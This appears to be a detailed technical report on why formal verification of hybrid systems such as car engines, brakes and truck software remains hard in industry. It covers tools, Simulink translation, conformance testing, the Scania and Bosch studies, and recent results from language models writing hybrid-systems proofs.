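Duggirala and colleagues verified Model III with C2E2. The model has four continuous variables: the air-fuel ratio, the engine's intake pressure, the controller's estimate of that pressure, and a running correction. Its four modes are startup, normal driving, high power and sensor failure.

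The model enters the power mode when the throttle angle reaches 70° and leaves it when the angle falls to 50°. The team's proof covers only a chosen family of driver behaviours, not every way of moving the throttle. For those behaviours, the team replaced the conditions on the angle with windows of time in which the model could switch modes.

C2E2 widens simulations into tubes. At the time, users had to supply their own bound on the gap between neighbouring paths, and every known tool failed to find one for the engine's equations. The team instead calculated a separate bound for each small region that a simulation passed through, by checking whether the equations pull nearby paths together there. By 2020 C2E2 calculated these bounds automatically (Althoff 2020). The team also replaced the engine's equations with simpler ones in the start-up and power modes.

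With these changes, C2E2 needed 53 simulations and 12 minutes to prove that the air-fuel ratio stays within 20% of its target in all modes. In about 10 minutes, it proved that the ratio stays within 2% of the target in normal driving after settling. It also rejected some requirements. For example, in the power mode the ratio stays within 5% of the target after the full settling time, but C2E2 showed in 45 seconds that it doesn't always stay within 5% after half that time.

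A similar 2% requirement failed on a more detailed engine model, the fuel-control model that Kapinski and colleagues used to demonstrate falsification, which includes a time delay. The results do not contradict each other, because that requirement also gave the ratio no time to settle after each press of the accelerator. But a manufacturer would want an answer for the more detailed model, and falsification could give one in minutes.

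*Statistical verification of the Toyota powertrain control verification benchmark* (Roohi, Wang and colleagues, 2017) reports the first verification result of any kind for Model I, a statistical one. The researchers simulated the C++ code generated from Toyota's Simulink model and concluded that the desired properties hold for at least 98% of the possible initial operating conditions.

A simple example shows why this reasoning works on a model that is too hard to prove things about. Suppose the requirement fails for more than 2% of conditions. Each randomly chosen run then has less than a 98% chance of passing, and the chance that 149 runs all pass is below 0.98¹⁴⁹, or about 5%. If all 149 pass, an engineer can be 95% confident that the requirement holds for at least 98% of conditions. The calculation doesn't depend on how many variables the model has, because the engineer only has to be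 able to run it.

But a statistical result of this kind is still a form of testing, and it allows the requirement to fail in up to 2% of conditions. The percentage also depends on how the engineer chooses the conditions. If drivers meet the failing conditions more often than they appear in the random selection, the failure rate on the road will be higher.

### Delays, look-up tables and frequent switching

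The features that make Model I realistic also make a full proof much harder. The model includes a delay because exhaust gas takes time to travel from the engine to the sensor that measures the air-fuel ratio. The sensor's next readings depend on the gas already in the pipe, so the state of the system includes the mixture at every point along the pipe. Kapinski and colleagues explain that ordinary differential equations would in theory need infinitely many variables to represent this. An engineer can approximate the pipe with a finite number of segments, but each segment adds a variable, and the proof then applies only to the approximation.

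A look-up table stores measured values that are hard to calculate from a formula, such as how much air enters the engine at different speeds and pressures. The controller or the engine model estimates the values in between. A table with 20 speeds and 20 pressures has 19 × 19 = 361 cells, each with its own formula for these estimates. A simulation follows a single point, so it needs only one cell at a time. A reachable set may cover several cells at once. The tool must then either follow the part in each cell separately, as if every cell were a mode, or use one formula loose enough to cover them all. Two such tables have up to 130,321 combinations of cells.

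Mode switches force a similar choice. If each switch splits the set in two, 20 switches produce about a million pieces. Ariadne failed on the spacecraft problem in 2025 because the spacecraft could abort its approach at any moment within a 30-minute window, and Ariadne could not recombine the huge number of paths that resulted.

Merging the pieces avoids this, but the overestimates from successive merges can build up. Suppose an engine keeps its air-fuel ratio within 0.1% of the target, and merging makes the computed range 10% wider at each switch. After 20 switches, the computed range extends 0.67% on either side of the target. After 32 switches it extends 2.1%, so the tool reports a possible violation of the 2% limit even though the engine has never come close to one.

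Frequent switching is less of a problem when the switches happen at known times, because every path then changes mode at the same moment and the set does not split as it crosses a boundary. The 2026 competition includes a brake model that switches 1,001 times on a schedule, and JuliaReach has a special algorithm to limit the error in such cases. Tools cannot use this shortcut when switches depend on the state of the engine or on when the driver presses the pedal.

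### Does the 2016 judgement still hold?

Kapinski and colleagues do not define "mature", but their complaints about formal methods make their meaning fairly clear. They write that the methods scale badly to large industrial systems and that control engineers find them hard to use. Many tools also need an extra model, which someone usually has to build by hand from the original. A mature tool in this sense would take a company's existing detailed model and return an answer without a specialist's help.

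Duggirala and colleagues instead asked whether a sound method could prove worthwhile requirements for equations as awkward as an engine's, and they showed that it could. They chose the driver behaviours, simplified two of the modes and adapted the tool themselves. This is a reasonable way to show that a technique works, but a company would still have much of the work to do on its own models.

The 2016 judgement probably still holds for engines by the engineers' standard. None of the problems in the 2026 linear and nonlinear categories combines delays, look-up tables and controller software as Toyota's hardest model does. The tools have become easier to use, and CORA's results on the random systems show that it can choose its own settings for large linear models. But developers were still choosing many settings by hand for the nonlinear problems in 2026.

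A firm might need to repeat a proof whenever it changes a product, so long-term support also matters. Althoff (2018) reported that nine tools competed in the linear category that year, including SpaceEx, Flow* and C2E2. In 2026, only CORA and JuliaReach did. A tool can remain useful after its developers stop competing, and other parts of the field are active. Sasaki (2026) reports that four tools tackled 12 problems with neural-network controllers, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Mitsch, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which covers theorem proving, has a co-author from Huawei. But most of the tools come from small university teams, and a company would have to consider who will fix bugs in ten years.

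That judgement applies to detailed models of complicated plants, but many safety questions don't need such models. Whether a car hits an obstacle depends mostly on its position, speed and steering, and CORA can check this for one planned path in two and a half minutes. Researchers have also used KeYmaera on simplified aircraft motion for ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system. The tools' limits are therefore a good explanation for the lack of proofs about engines, but a weaker one for the lack of proofs about how vehicles and robots move.

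## Why is it hard to obtain a model and a requirement that can be proved?

Even a much better tool would need a model it can read and a requirement it can check, and many companies have neither. The model also has to match the machine closely enough for a proof about the model to apply to the machine.

In about 2013, Jin, Deshmukh and colleagues at Toyota described these problems in *Challenges of Applying Formal Methods to Automotive Control Systems*. They wrote that industrial models may contain old code, parts in proprietary formats, and black boxes, which engineers can run without knowing their equations. They considered it "nearly impossible" to simplify such a model while keeping it both accurate and sound. Their paper covers controllers and plants together, so it bears directly on hybrid proofs. But it also calls for research into simulation-based methods, which they were developing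 themselves, so they had some reason to stress the difficulties of proof.

### Translating Simulink models

Hybrid-systems tools need equations, guards and resets, while most companies have Simulink diagrams. An engineer can run a diagram and see what it does, but there is no complete definition of what every block does in every case. *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers* (Ishii, Tomita and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a block that multiplies 127 by 2 using signed 8-bit integers, which cannot exceed 127. The block outputs either 127 or −2, depending on one setting, but a translator that treats it as ordinary multiplication gets 254.

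Even MathWorks, which makes Simulink, has trouble keeping its own tools consistent. Ishii and colleagues built small models around single blocks and compared the simulator's results with those of Simulink Design Verifier, the company's proof tool. The two agreed in 94% of tests for the 2020 version and 96% for the 2025 version. The failures included timeouts and error messages as well as wrong answers. A rival checker passed every test, but the team had used the tests to fix many of the checker's bugs, and one team member works for the company that sells it. The experiment covered ten basic types of block, all updating at fixed time steps, so it is evidence about controller software and not about continuous motion.

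Translation into a hybrid automaton is harder. Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues called it "time consuming and error prone" in their 2015 conference slides, *Stochastic Local Search for Falsification of Hybrid Systems*. A year later, in *SL2SX Translator*, Minopoli and Frehse presented a tool that does part of the translation. It turns each basic block into a small automaton and connects the automata the way the diagram connects the blocks. It also keeps the original names and layout so that an engineer can compare the two versions. For blocks it doesn't support, the tool inserts an empty placeholder with the right inputs and outputs, which the user has to fill in by hand.

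One difficulty is that Simulink and hybrid automata have different rules about when to switch modes. A Simulink model switches as soon as the switching condition is true. A standard hybrid automaton may switch then or wait as long as the current mode's domain allows. Suppose a heater should turn off at 22°C and the domain of its "on" mode extends to 23°C. The Simulink heater turns off at 22°C, while the automaton can turn off anywhere between 22 and 23°C. A proof that the room stays below 22.5°C would then fail because of behaviour that the original model doesn't have. SL2SX avoids this by adding a condition that forces the automaton to switch immediately.

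But that creates a problem with conditions such as "switch when x is greater than 0". If x rises steadily from 0, there is no first moment at which it is greater than 0, so "immediately" has no meaning. This problem doesn't arise in a simulator, which advances time in steps. SL2SX replaces the condition with "x is at least a very small positive number".

Minopoli and Frehse tried SL2SX on two of MathWorks' example models. It translated the model of a swinging pendulum completely. The model of a simplified car suspension needed manual work, because SL2SX did not support the block that represents a sudden step in the road or the blocks that bundle signals together. SpaceEx then computed ten seconds of the car's motion in about half a second, so the translation was more of an obstacle than the calculation. SL2SX is also limited to linear equations, because SpaceEx is, so it can't be used for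 engines like Toyota's. Minopoli and Frehse thought that fully automatic translation was not plausible.

Progress since then has been slow. *Combining Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis for Safe and Resilient Intelligent Hybrid Systems* (Blohm, Herber and Remke, 2024) reported that many methods for verifying Simulink models, including Simulink Design Verifier, were limited to models that change only in discrete steps. Some translators handle hybrid models, including Simulink2dL, which produces input for deductive proof. But the paper's own method covered only some types of block, and users had to combine the resulting automata by hand.

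Two systems from Volvo's truck business show how large the task can be. In *Simulink to UPPAAL Statistical Model Checker*, Filipovikj, Mahmud and colleagues translated a prototype electronic braking system with 320 blocks. Of the 174 blocks that performed calculations, only 10 changed continuously. The other system, a speed limiter already in operation, had 4,845 blocks and about 300 requirements. The team translated 94 blocks, all from one component.

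Where engineers had written their own code inside a block, the team modelled the block's declared inputs and outputs but did not verify the code. According to MathWorks' *Supported and Unsupported Simulink Blocks*, Simulink Design Verifier can similarly replace a block it doesn't support with a stub that has the same connections but none of the behaviour, though the results may then be incomplete.

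After all this work, the Volvo team obtained statistical results instead of proofs. One requirement was that the signal from a press on the brake pedal must reach the wheel within 200 milliseconds. From 36 simulated runs, the team could conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of meeting this deadline was at least 90%. A truck maker would want a much higher probability for its brakes, and establishing it would take many more runs.

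### Verifying parts without equations

Another approach is to leave the black boxes untranslated. Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017) observed in *DryVR* that many vehicle systems combine simple switching logic with complicated physics. In an emergency braking system, the code that decides when to brake may be short and readable, while the vehicle has hundreds of parameters. Users of their tool, DryVR, therefore specify the modes and the time windows in which the system can switch between them. The tool needs only a simulator for the motion within each mode.

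Like C2E2, DryVR widens simulated paths into tubes, but it has no equations for calculating how far neighbouring paths can drift apart, so it estimates the drift from sample runs. The simplest version assumes that the gap between two paths grows by a factor of at most Keᵞᵗ in t seconds, and searches for small values of K and γ that fit all the samples. If K is 1 and γ is 0.2, two cars that start a metre apart are at most 1.5 m apart after two seconds.

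A bound that fits the samples may still be wrong elsewhere. Fan and colleagues use a standard result from learning theory to limit this risk. The tool needs at least (1/ε) ln(1/δ) independent samples to give confidence 1 − δ that the bound fails in less than a fraction ε of cases. For 95% confidence that the bound fails in less than 1% of cases, the tool needs 300 samples.

In practice DryVR needed few simulations, partly because each one supplies hundreds or thousands of points in time. Points from the same simulation are not independent, so the formula does not strictly apply to them, but the team also checked the bounds on 1,000 new simulations. Bounds learned from more than 20 simulations were correct for over 99.9% of the points. DryVR took a few minutes per problem to verify requirements for an automatic transmission, emergency braking, merging and overtaking, or to find a counterexample.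 It also handled a more complicated version of Toyota's engine model than earlier proofs had.

This is a weaker guarantee than a proof. The tubes contain every possible path only if the learned bound is correct everywhere, and a bound that is wrong in one case in a thousand might be wrong in the case that leads to a crash. The result also describes the simulator, which may not behave like the vehicle.

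### When the machine differs from the model

If a car's brakes deliver 5 m/s², the stopping-distance proof requires the car to be at least 42.8 m from an obstacle before it accelerates from 20 m/s. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s². The car still covers 2.0 m while accelerating to 20.2 m/s, but braking now takes 20.2²/(2 × 4) = 51.0 m. It needs 53.0 m in total, so a car that starts 42.8 m away is 10.2 m short and hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s, or 33 km/h.

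If the designer had entered b = 4 instead of 5, the formula would have given 53.0 m. But the designer has to choose a number, and a cautious one makes the car less useful. With b = 4, the car won't accelerate on a dry road at some distances where it could do so safely. On ice, where b might be 1 m/s², it would need 206 m, and a car that always kept that distance would be useless in a city. Any model has this weakness, including the world models proposed for guaranteed-safe AI.

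Conformance testing is one way to find out how far a machine departs from its model. Engineers give both the same starting conditions and inputs, then compare the outputs. In *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014), Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues at Arizona State University and Toyota measure the difference in time and value. Two runs count as close if every point on one has a counterpart on the other within τ seconds and ε units.

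The tolerance in time matters because small delays can look like large errors. If the model's brakes engage at 1.00 seconds and the real ones at 1.05, the two decelerations differ by 5 m/s² for 0.05 seconds, although the cars behave almost identically. With τ set to 0.05 seconds, this difference no longer counts as an error.

Abbas and colleagues treat the comparison as a falsification problem, in which S-TaLiRo searches for an input that makes the two outputs differ by more than the tolerance. S-TaLiRo only has to run the machine and record its output, so the method also works for black boxes.

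Abbas and colleagues argue that companies often can't test a machine thoroughly against its requirements without a model, because some requirements exist only in prose and the internal state of bought-in components may be largely hidden. A complex machine can also meet every written requirement and still do something undesirable that nobody thought to forbid, which a comparison with a trusted model could expose.

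Conformance can also help to extend a proof about the model to the real machine. If the real car's position is always within 2 m of the model's, and the model provably stops at least 2 m before the obstacle, then the real car doesn't hit it. It is difficult to establish that the positions always stay that close, because the search covers a finite number of runs. Abbas and colleagues therefore describe their method as "best effort", with a probabilistic guarantee.

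The length of each test matters too. Suppose the model and the real car both begin braking at 20.2 m/s, the model at 5 m/s² and the car at 4 m/s². Their positions differ by half a metre after one second and by 8 m after four. An engineer who stopped the test after one second and accepted differences of up to a metre would conclude that the car conforms to the model. Testing on a dry track also can't show how the brakes perform in the rain.

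The paper's fuel-control example avoids such problems because it doesn't involve a real engine. The "implementation" is a detailed computer model with look-up tables, and the "model" is a simpler version that researchers made for formal analysis. Comparing two computer models is useful because a company could prove a requirement for a simple model and then check how far a detailed one departs from it. But someone would still have to compare the detailed model with the engine.

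### Checking the model while the machine runs

ModelPlex checks whether the model matches the real system during operation, under the actual weather and brake conditions. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) uses the example of a water tank that must never overflow. The proved model limits inflow to (m − x)/ε, where m is the maximum level, x the current level and ε the longest time before the controller can act again. If a 10-litre tank holds 9.5 litres and the controller acts at least once a second, the inflow can be at most 0.5 litres per second.

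The monitor checks each command against this limit before it reaches the valves. It also checks whether the new water level is consistent with the model, since a mismatch would reveal a leak or a faulty valve. If either check fails, the monitor switches to a fallback action, such as closing the inlet.

This also reduces the work of translation, because the monitor checks what the controller does and the controller's own code can remain unverified. A company could prove a model of a few lines and leave its production controller in Simulink. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the method to produce verified programs for the controller and its monitors, and tried them on ordinary robot hardware. By their account, the main remaining assumption is that the physical environment behaves as modeled, which the monitors check during operation.

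However, a monitor can detect a mismatch too late. In the stopping example, the weak brakes have no visible effect until the car starts to brake. It then loses 0.4 m/s instead of 0.5 in the first tenth of a second, which a good speed sensor could detect. But the fallback action is to brake, and the car is already braking as hard as it can.

Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that the fallback is provably safe only if the designer has assumed a maximum deviation between the machine and the model and left enough margin for it. Without that assumption, ModelPlex still reacts at the first measurement that doesn't fit the model, but it can only reduce the danger. To guarantee that the car stops on a wet road, the designer would have to allow for braking at 4 m/s² from the start, so the distance would again be 53.0 m.

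### Writing the requirement

Jin and colleagues reported that industrial requirements are rarely in a form that verification tools can process. Engineers write them in careful prose, and some state only a broad aim, such as lower exhaust emissions, without the component targets that would achieve it.

A typical requirement, from the Volvo speed limiter, is that the controller "shall be able to handle road speed limit requests down to 5 km/h". To turn this into a specification, an engineer must decide what "handle" means. The truck might have to slow to 5 km/h within a certain time, or the controller might only have to accept the request. The requirement also does not specify how far the truck may exceed the limit before its speed settles, or what should happen on a steep hill.

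Even a precise requirement can change meaning when it is translated into formal logic. One requirement for Volvo's braking system was that if a wheel's slip rate exceeds 0.2, the brake torque must be zero. The formula that Filipovikj and colleagues printed joins the two conditions with "and" instead of "if … then". Taken literally, it requires the slip rate to exceed 0.2 at all times, so a wheel that never slips would meet the written requirement but fail the formal one. The rest of their set-up may correct for this, but an engineer would have to understand both the logic and the tool to be sure.

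Some qualities are hard to express in logic. Deshmukh and colleagues listed comfort and drivability among the things a car maker wants, alongside safety, fuel efficiency and low emissions. A limit on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, would be an imperfect definition of a smooth ride. If the limit were 2 m/s³, a car that lurched at 1.9 m/s³ throughout a journey would pass and one that reached 2.1 m/s³ for a moment would fail, although most passengers would prefer the second car. Jin and colleagues considered it an open question how to combine temporal logic with the qualities that control engineers usually use, such as stability and resistance to disturbances.

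This objection is weaker for safety proofs. "The car never passes the obstacle" is easy to write as d ≥ 0, where d is the car's distance to the obstacle. A company can prove that requirement and test comfort on the road.

### Mining requirements from simulations

If nobody has written a precise requirement, engineers can try to extract one from the design. They write a sentence with a number left blank, and a tool such as S-TaLiRo or Breach uses falsification to fill it in. Jin and colleagues call this requirement mining, and they call the sentence a template. For a fuel controller, the template might be "after the driver presses the accelerator, the air-fuel ratio returns to within 2% of its target in at most p seconds". If the ratio takes 1.2, 1.4 and 1.7 seconds to return in the first simulations, the tool proposes p = 1.7 and searches for a run that takes longer. If the longest it finds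 takes 2.3 seconds, the mined requirement has p = 2.3.

Jin and colleagues applied the method to what they called a fairly complicated industrial design. An engineer can review the result and decide whether 2.3 seconds is acceptable. If it is, the company has a precise requirement to check the next version of the controller against.

A mined requirement describes what the design does, including its mistakes. For example, the flawed stopping rule lets the car accelerate at 42 m, when it needs 42.8 m. With the template "the car never passes the obstacle by more than p metres", mining would give a p of about 0.81. A tool might even prove that the design meets this requirement, but the car still crashes. The engineer has to notice that p should have been zero.

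The falsification search may also miss the worst case, so the mined number may be too low. An engineer still has to write the template, though Jin and colleagues hoped that learning algorithms might one day make templates unnecessary.

### Help from language models

Language models can now write some hybrid models from descriptions in English. *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 20 problems adapted from difficult undergraduate physics questions about motion. Each problem had a known answer, so a program could check whether the formal model led to it. Given five attempts at each problem, OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 14, compared with 9 for GPT-4.1 and 4 for GPT-4o. o3's best attempts at the other six may have been correct, but they were too complicated for the program to check. Because language models have improved so quickly,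 newer ones can probably do better than o3's 70%.

One problem in the paper asks for the average speed of an object that covers half its distance at one speed and spends half the remaining time at each of two others. An initial formal model allowed every stage of the journey to last zero seconds, in which case the object didn't move and any average speed counted as correct. After Kabra and colleagues fixed this, the textbook answer still failed the check, because it depends on unstated assumptions that the distance isn't zero and that certain speeds are positive. Writing a formal model can therefore reveal assumptions that people overlook, whether a person or a language model writes it.

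The task would be harder for a company, which would have no answer key and so couldn't easily tell which of five attempts was right. Kabra and colleagues suggest comparing a model's predictions with measurements from test runs, which is a form of conformance testing. The company would also often start from thousands of Simulink blocks and old code instead of a paragraph of clear English. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes fully automatic model generation as becoming feasible in some structured domains, but leaves mixed discrete and continuous behaviour, and physical realism, to future research.

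Language models are also getting better at the proofs themselves. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* that their system verified all five of their case studies and designed controllers for four. They say that earlier automatic methods could not handle any of the five. Such a system could make proofs much cheaper for a company that already has a good model, but a proof can't establish whether the company's brakes will deliver 5 m/s² in the rain.

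## What do proofs cost in skilled labour, and is AI changing that?

A company with a good model and a precise requirement still needs someone to produce the proof. One of the most detailed accounts of that work is *Formal Verification in Automotive Industry* (Nyberg, Gurov and colleagues, 2018), which summarises six case studies that Scania, a Swedish truck and bus manufacturer, ran over eight years. It reports that, despite some successes, Scania had "so far failed" to introduce formal techniques on a larger scale. Four of the five team members worked at Scania and were trying to bring these methods into the company, so they had little reason to exaggerate the difficulties.

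All six studies concern software or its requirements, and none includes a model of a truck's motion. They therefore cover only part of the skilled labour a hybrid proof would need.

### Eight years of trials at Scania

About 1,000 of Scania's 4,000 research and development engineers worked on the trucks' electrical systems, mainly on software for the small computers that control the vehicle. Their most common training was in mechanical engineering, and few had studied computer science. They learned programming from colleagues. The same engineer often handled the requirements, design, code and tests for a component, and the company deliberately kept documentation light.

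Scania changed some part of its vehicles every week, usually the software, instead of grouping changes into model years. It treated a city bus and an eight-wheel-drive mining truck as two configurations of one product. Each update added only a little new code, so most of the software was old.

The people who carried out the case studies had some experience with formal methods but were not experts, and researchers helped them. Master's students did much of the work as thesis projects, which took several months each.

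Three of the studies tried to prove that C code met its requirements. An engineer annotates each function with the conditions its inputs must meet and the results it must deliver. A tool called VCC then tries to prove that the code satisfies these annotations.

The team had most success with a module that controls a truck's steering system. Of its 27 requirements, 14 were suitable for verification because they defined outputs in terms of inputs and applied to that module alone. The team verified ten of these and ran out of time for the other four. It also found a possible contradiction between two requirements. VCC checked the finished module in less than three minutes, so almost all of the effort was human work.

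The team had less success with a module that calculates torque losses, and never managed to prove that the total loss stays within a given range. VCC could not handle floating-point numbers, the usual way computers store decimals, and Scania's code often uses them. The module's specification was also too vague. The third module only monitors another module's output, to catch a clutch that engages when it shouldn't. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that firms could prove small monitors like this one correct, instead of the large modules they monitor.

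Another study compared two model checkers on the component that estimates how much fuel is left. Simulink Design Verifier worked directly on the existing Simulink model, and engineers found it fairly easy to write requirements as blocks. The tool took between one second and four minutes to check each requirement, which worried the team because the component was simple.

The other model checker, Uppaal, was faster, checking one requirement in 0.2 seconds. But the engineers first had to rebuild the component by hand as a timed automaton, a simpler kind of hybrid automaton whose only continuous variables are clocks. They needed extra supervision, struggled to match parts of the automaton to parts of the real component, and ran out of time before checking every requirement.

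The remaining two studies also involved the steering system. In one, a tool generated tests automatically from requirements in temporal logic. The team could not translate 11 of the initial 32 requirements. The tool missed two of ten planted errors, while Scania's existing tests missed three. In the other, the team broke down a safety goal for the steering system into requirements for individual modules and checked that each level followed from the one below. Nyberg and colleagues called this "truly difficult", even though the high-level requirements looked simple.

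In every study, the written requirements were ambiguous, so the team interpreted them by reading the code or the Simulink model. Nyberg and colleagues worried that they had only verified that the software does what it does. As with a requirement mined from simulations, any mistake in the code would become part of the requirement, and the proof would still succeed.

Nyberg and colleagues list 17 obstacles to formal verification and eight enablers, which are things that make it easier to adopt. Grouped by subject, they are:

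| Subject | Obstacles | Enablers |
|---|---|---|
| People and effort | Users need a deep understanding of the tool and method; formalising requirements is hard; modelling code formally is hard; manual work takes a long time; the firm must recruit new people; staff resist changes to their process | Automation; feedback to users |
| Tools | Missing features, such as floating-point numbers; poor performance on larger problems | Methods that are already efficient in some cases |
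| Requirements | Low quality; sometimes none at all | A familiar way to write them formally |
| Software | Unnecessary complexity; bad architecture; old code; generic code with many parameters; many product variants | Restrictions on how engineers write code; monitors for small parts of the code; standard architectures |
| Business case | Little evidence that the methods are mature and efficient; process standards do not require them | Many new safety-critical products |

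Low-quality requirements were the only obstacle, and automation the only enabler, that came up in all four kinds of study. Managers generally liked the idea of formal verification but didn't understand how much effort and skill it needed. Nyberg and colleagues describe a Catch-22, in which the methods need a large investment before they work well, but companies want evidence that they work before investing.

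### What a plant model would add

*Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent Scania project, which verified a module that warns the driver when the power-steering fluid is low. The software reads a sensor every 10 milliseconds. A timer counts up while the level is low and down otherwise, and a dashboard warning appears when the timer reaches a threshold. The proof covers every possible sequence of sensor readings, but it doesn't show that the driver gets the warning before the steering becomes heavy.

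To prove that, an engineer would have to model the fluid. Suppose half a litre remains when the sensor first detects a low level, and the worst leak loses 0.05 litres per second. The fluid then runs out after ten seconds. If the timer takes two seconds to reach its threshold, the driver has eight seconds to stop. But fluid sloshing over the sensor in a bend would make the timer count down and delay the warning. The engineer would need equations for the leak and the sloshing, measurements to support them, and an invariant that connects the fluid level to the timer.

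A firm could save some of this effort by verifying a short model of the controller instead of its full C code. Scania's mechanical engineers would also find the physics easier than the logic. But the firm would need people who understand both, or a team that combines the two skills.

### Learning the methods

Brugger, Denis and Müller at ETH Zurich interviewed people who prove software correct, and analysed 29 of the 30 interviews in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025). Nineteen of the 29 interviewees said the work takes a lot of expertise, 12 mentioned a steep learning curve, and nine said it requires a different way of thinking from ordinary programming.

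The interviewees already knew how to write proofs, and 17 of the 30 had helped develop tools they used, so newcomers would probably find the work harder. Most were academics, although nearly all discussed a project with industry. The counts cover only people who raised a subject in an open conversation, and others might have agreed if asked directly.

Many engineers at Bosch, which makes car parts and their software, had trouble even reading formal notation. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 41 of them, about half of whom had less than two years' experience with formal methods. Of the 41, 44% found formal notation at least slightly hard to understand, and 34% found it at least slightly easy. Among the 11 who rated themselves experts, five found it hard and three found it easy.

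The Bosch engineers had more trouble with specifications that contradict each other, and 73% found these hard to identify. One gave the example of a variable x that must be both below 10 and above 20. That contradiction is obvious, but it is easy to miss if one of the conditions uses y instead and a line somewhere else sets y equal to x.

The survey covered model checking of specifications, not hybrid proofs, but one safety engineer thought mistakes were easiest to find in true-or-false formulas, much harder to find in statements about time, and harder still in specifications of continuous behaviour. This is only one person's opinion, but it suggests that hybrid specifications would take longer to learn.

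Better tools could make formal methods easier to learn. Kaleeswaran and colleagues built one that explains a model checker's counterexample in terms of the engineer's requirements and components. They showed it to 13 Bosch engineers who knew formal methods, and most found its explanations quicker and easier to understand than the raw output. The experiment had no control group, and the team was testing its own tool.

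### Writing the annotations

Amilon and colleagues measured how long it takes to specify and verify a small module whose code already exists. A verification engineer needed about two weeks each for the steering-fluid module and a module that stops an electric truck's gearbox from engaging when the motor could overspeed. For each module, the engineer spent one day describing which outside functions it may call and most of the remaining time on contracts, which are annotations that state what each function requires and guarantees.

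The team's simplified example is a function that adds one to a timer or subtracts one from it, and keeps the result between a minimum and a maximum. Its contract has to say that:

- the minimum is no greater than the maximum, and both fit within the range of numbers the computer can store;
- the function changes nothing else in memory;
- the result is the timer plus or minus one, or the nearest limit if that falls outside the range.

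The steering-fluid module has 88 lines of code and 236 lines of contracts. A programmer would take most of what is in the contracts for granted, but the tool needs all of it. Once the contracts were complete, the tool proved everything in about eight seconds.

At two weeks for every 88 lines, 100,000 lines of code would take about 2,300 weeks, or roughly 50 years of one engineer's time. The figure could be lower, because modules can share contracts, or higher, because larger modules are harder to verify. The modules in the earlier case studies took months instead of weeks. The difference may reflect progress, but it may also be because the modules were different and students did much of the work on the earlier ones.

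Some of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees also described the specification as the bottleneck. Seven said requirements are difficult to express formally, and five said it is hard to choose how much a specification should demand. A proof is useless if the specification demands too little, and may be impossible if it demands too much.

### Finding the proof

Twelve of the 29 interviewees named the proof itself as one of the hardest parts of the work. Sixteen users of automated tools worried about speed, because an engineer who has to wait for each answer can't try many ideas.

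Hybrid proofs need even more help from people. Mitsch and Platzer (2017) argue in *The KeYmaera X Proof IDE* that engineers must be able to contribute what they know about the design.

A problem from Kabra and colleagues' work on automatic proofs shows what kind of insight this can take. A forest department has to keep the numbers of prey and predators above certain minimums for an unlimited time. It can add animals but not remove them, and it never knows how long it will have to wait before it can add more. Suppose the number of prey x and predators y change according to:

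x′ = x − 0.1xy

y′ = 0.02xy − 0.5y

Because predators eat prey, the two populations usually rise and fall in cycles, and it is hard to say how low they might go. But with 25 prey and 10 predators, the prey gain and lose 25 animals in each unit of time and the predators gain and lose 5, so neither number changes. The department can therefore add enough animals to reach those numbers, and the populations will stay there however long it has to wait.

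This works if the forest starts with at most 25 prey and 10 predators, and if the minimums are no higher than those numbers. Someone who notices the balance point has the difficult idea but still has to choose the right proof rules. Kabra and colleagues' version proves the result for all rates at once, so it uses symbols instead of these numbers.

Figures for the human effort that goes into a hybrid proof are rare. In one reported case, an expert took three days to prove by hand that a nuclear plant's cooling system could absorb enough heat without using too much coolant. The figure is anecdotal and covers only the proof, not the time spent on the model or the requirement.

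### Redoing the proof after a change

A firm may have to pay for a proof more than once. Twelve of the 29 people in Brugger and colleagues' study said proofs are hard to maintain as software changes. Eight complained of unstable proofs, which can fail after a small change to a definition elsewhere. Brugger and colleagues conclude that verification suits code that has stopped changing. Yet some interviewees recommended starting early in a project, when the code changes most.

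This is a serious problem for a company like Scania, which makes changes every week. Nyberg and colleagues did not explicitly discuss maintenance, so they probably understate the labour needed in the long term.

The work a change causes depends on which part of the proof it affects. The stopping-distance proof covers every braking rate b, so a car with stronger brakes needs no new proof. If the designer also lets the car coast at a steady speed, the proof needs one more case, but the cases for braking and accelerating stay the same. The car may coast only if d ≥ v²/(2b) + vT.

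Now suppose that new brakes take 0.3 seconds to start working. At 20 m/s the car travels another 6 m in that time, so it needs 46 m to stop instead of 40 m. The invariant d ≥ v²/(2b) no longer guarantees that the car can stop in time. An engineer has to find a new invariant and redo every step that relied on the old one. The minimum distance at which the car may accelerate also rises, from 42.8 m to about 48.9 m.

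Changes outside the verified part can also undermine a proof, because a proof about one module often assumes something about how other modules use it. A change to one of those modules may make the assumption false. Brugger and colleagues point out that verification tools can't detect this when nobody has verified the changed module.

### Hybrid proofs written by AI

Language models have started to find hybrid-systems proofs that used to require an expert. Kabra and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to KeYmaera X. GPT-5 analyses the problem in words and proposes a proof script, KeYmaera X runs the script and reports where it fails, and GPT-5 summarises the result and tries again. The summaries made a large difference. When the team replaced them with a full list of earlier attempts, the system solved only two of the five problems.

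Kabra and colleagues gave the system two trials on each problem. In each trial, four copies ran at once until one found a proof or their combined cost reached $12.

| Problem | Cost of the two trials | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant cooling | $6.90 and $5.80 | 47 and 40 |
| Train with air brakes | $7.00 and $5.20 | 44 and 31 |
| Prey and predators | $12.00 (no proof) and $3.60 | 93 and 28 |
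| Chemical reaction | $2.00 and $3.70 | 17 and 32 |
| Oscillator | $3.30 and $5.50 | 27 and 41 |

Nine of the ten trials produced a proof, at an average cost of about $6 per proof. The cooling system, which had taken a human expert three days, took the AI less than an hour in both trials. If an expert costs $100 an hour, three eight-hour days cost $2,400, several hundred times the AI's average cost per proof.

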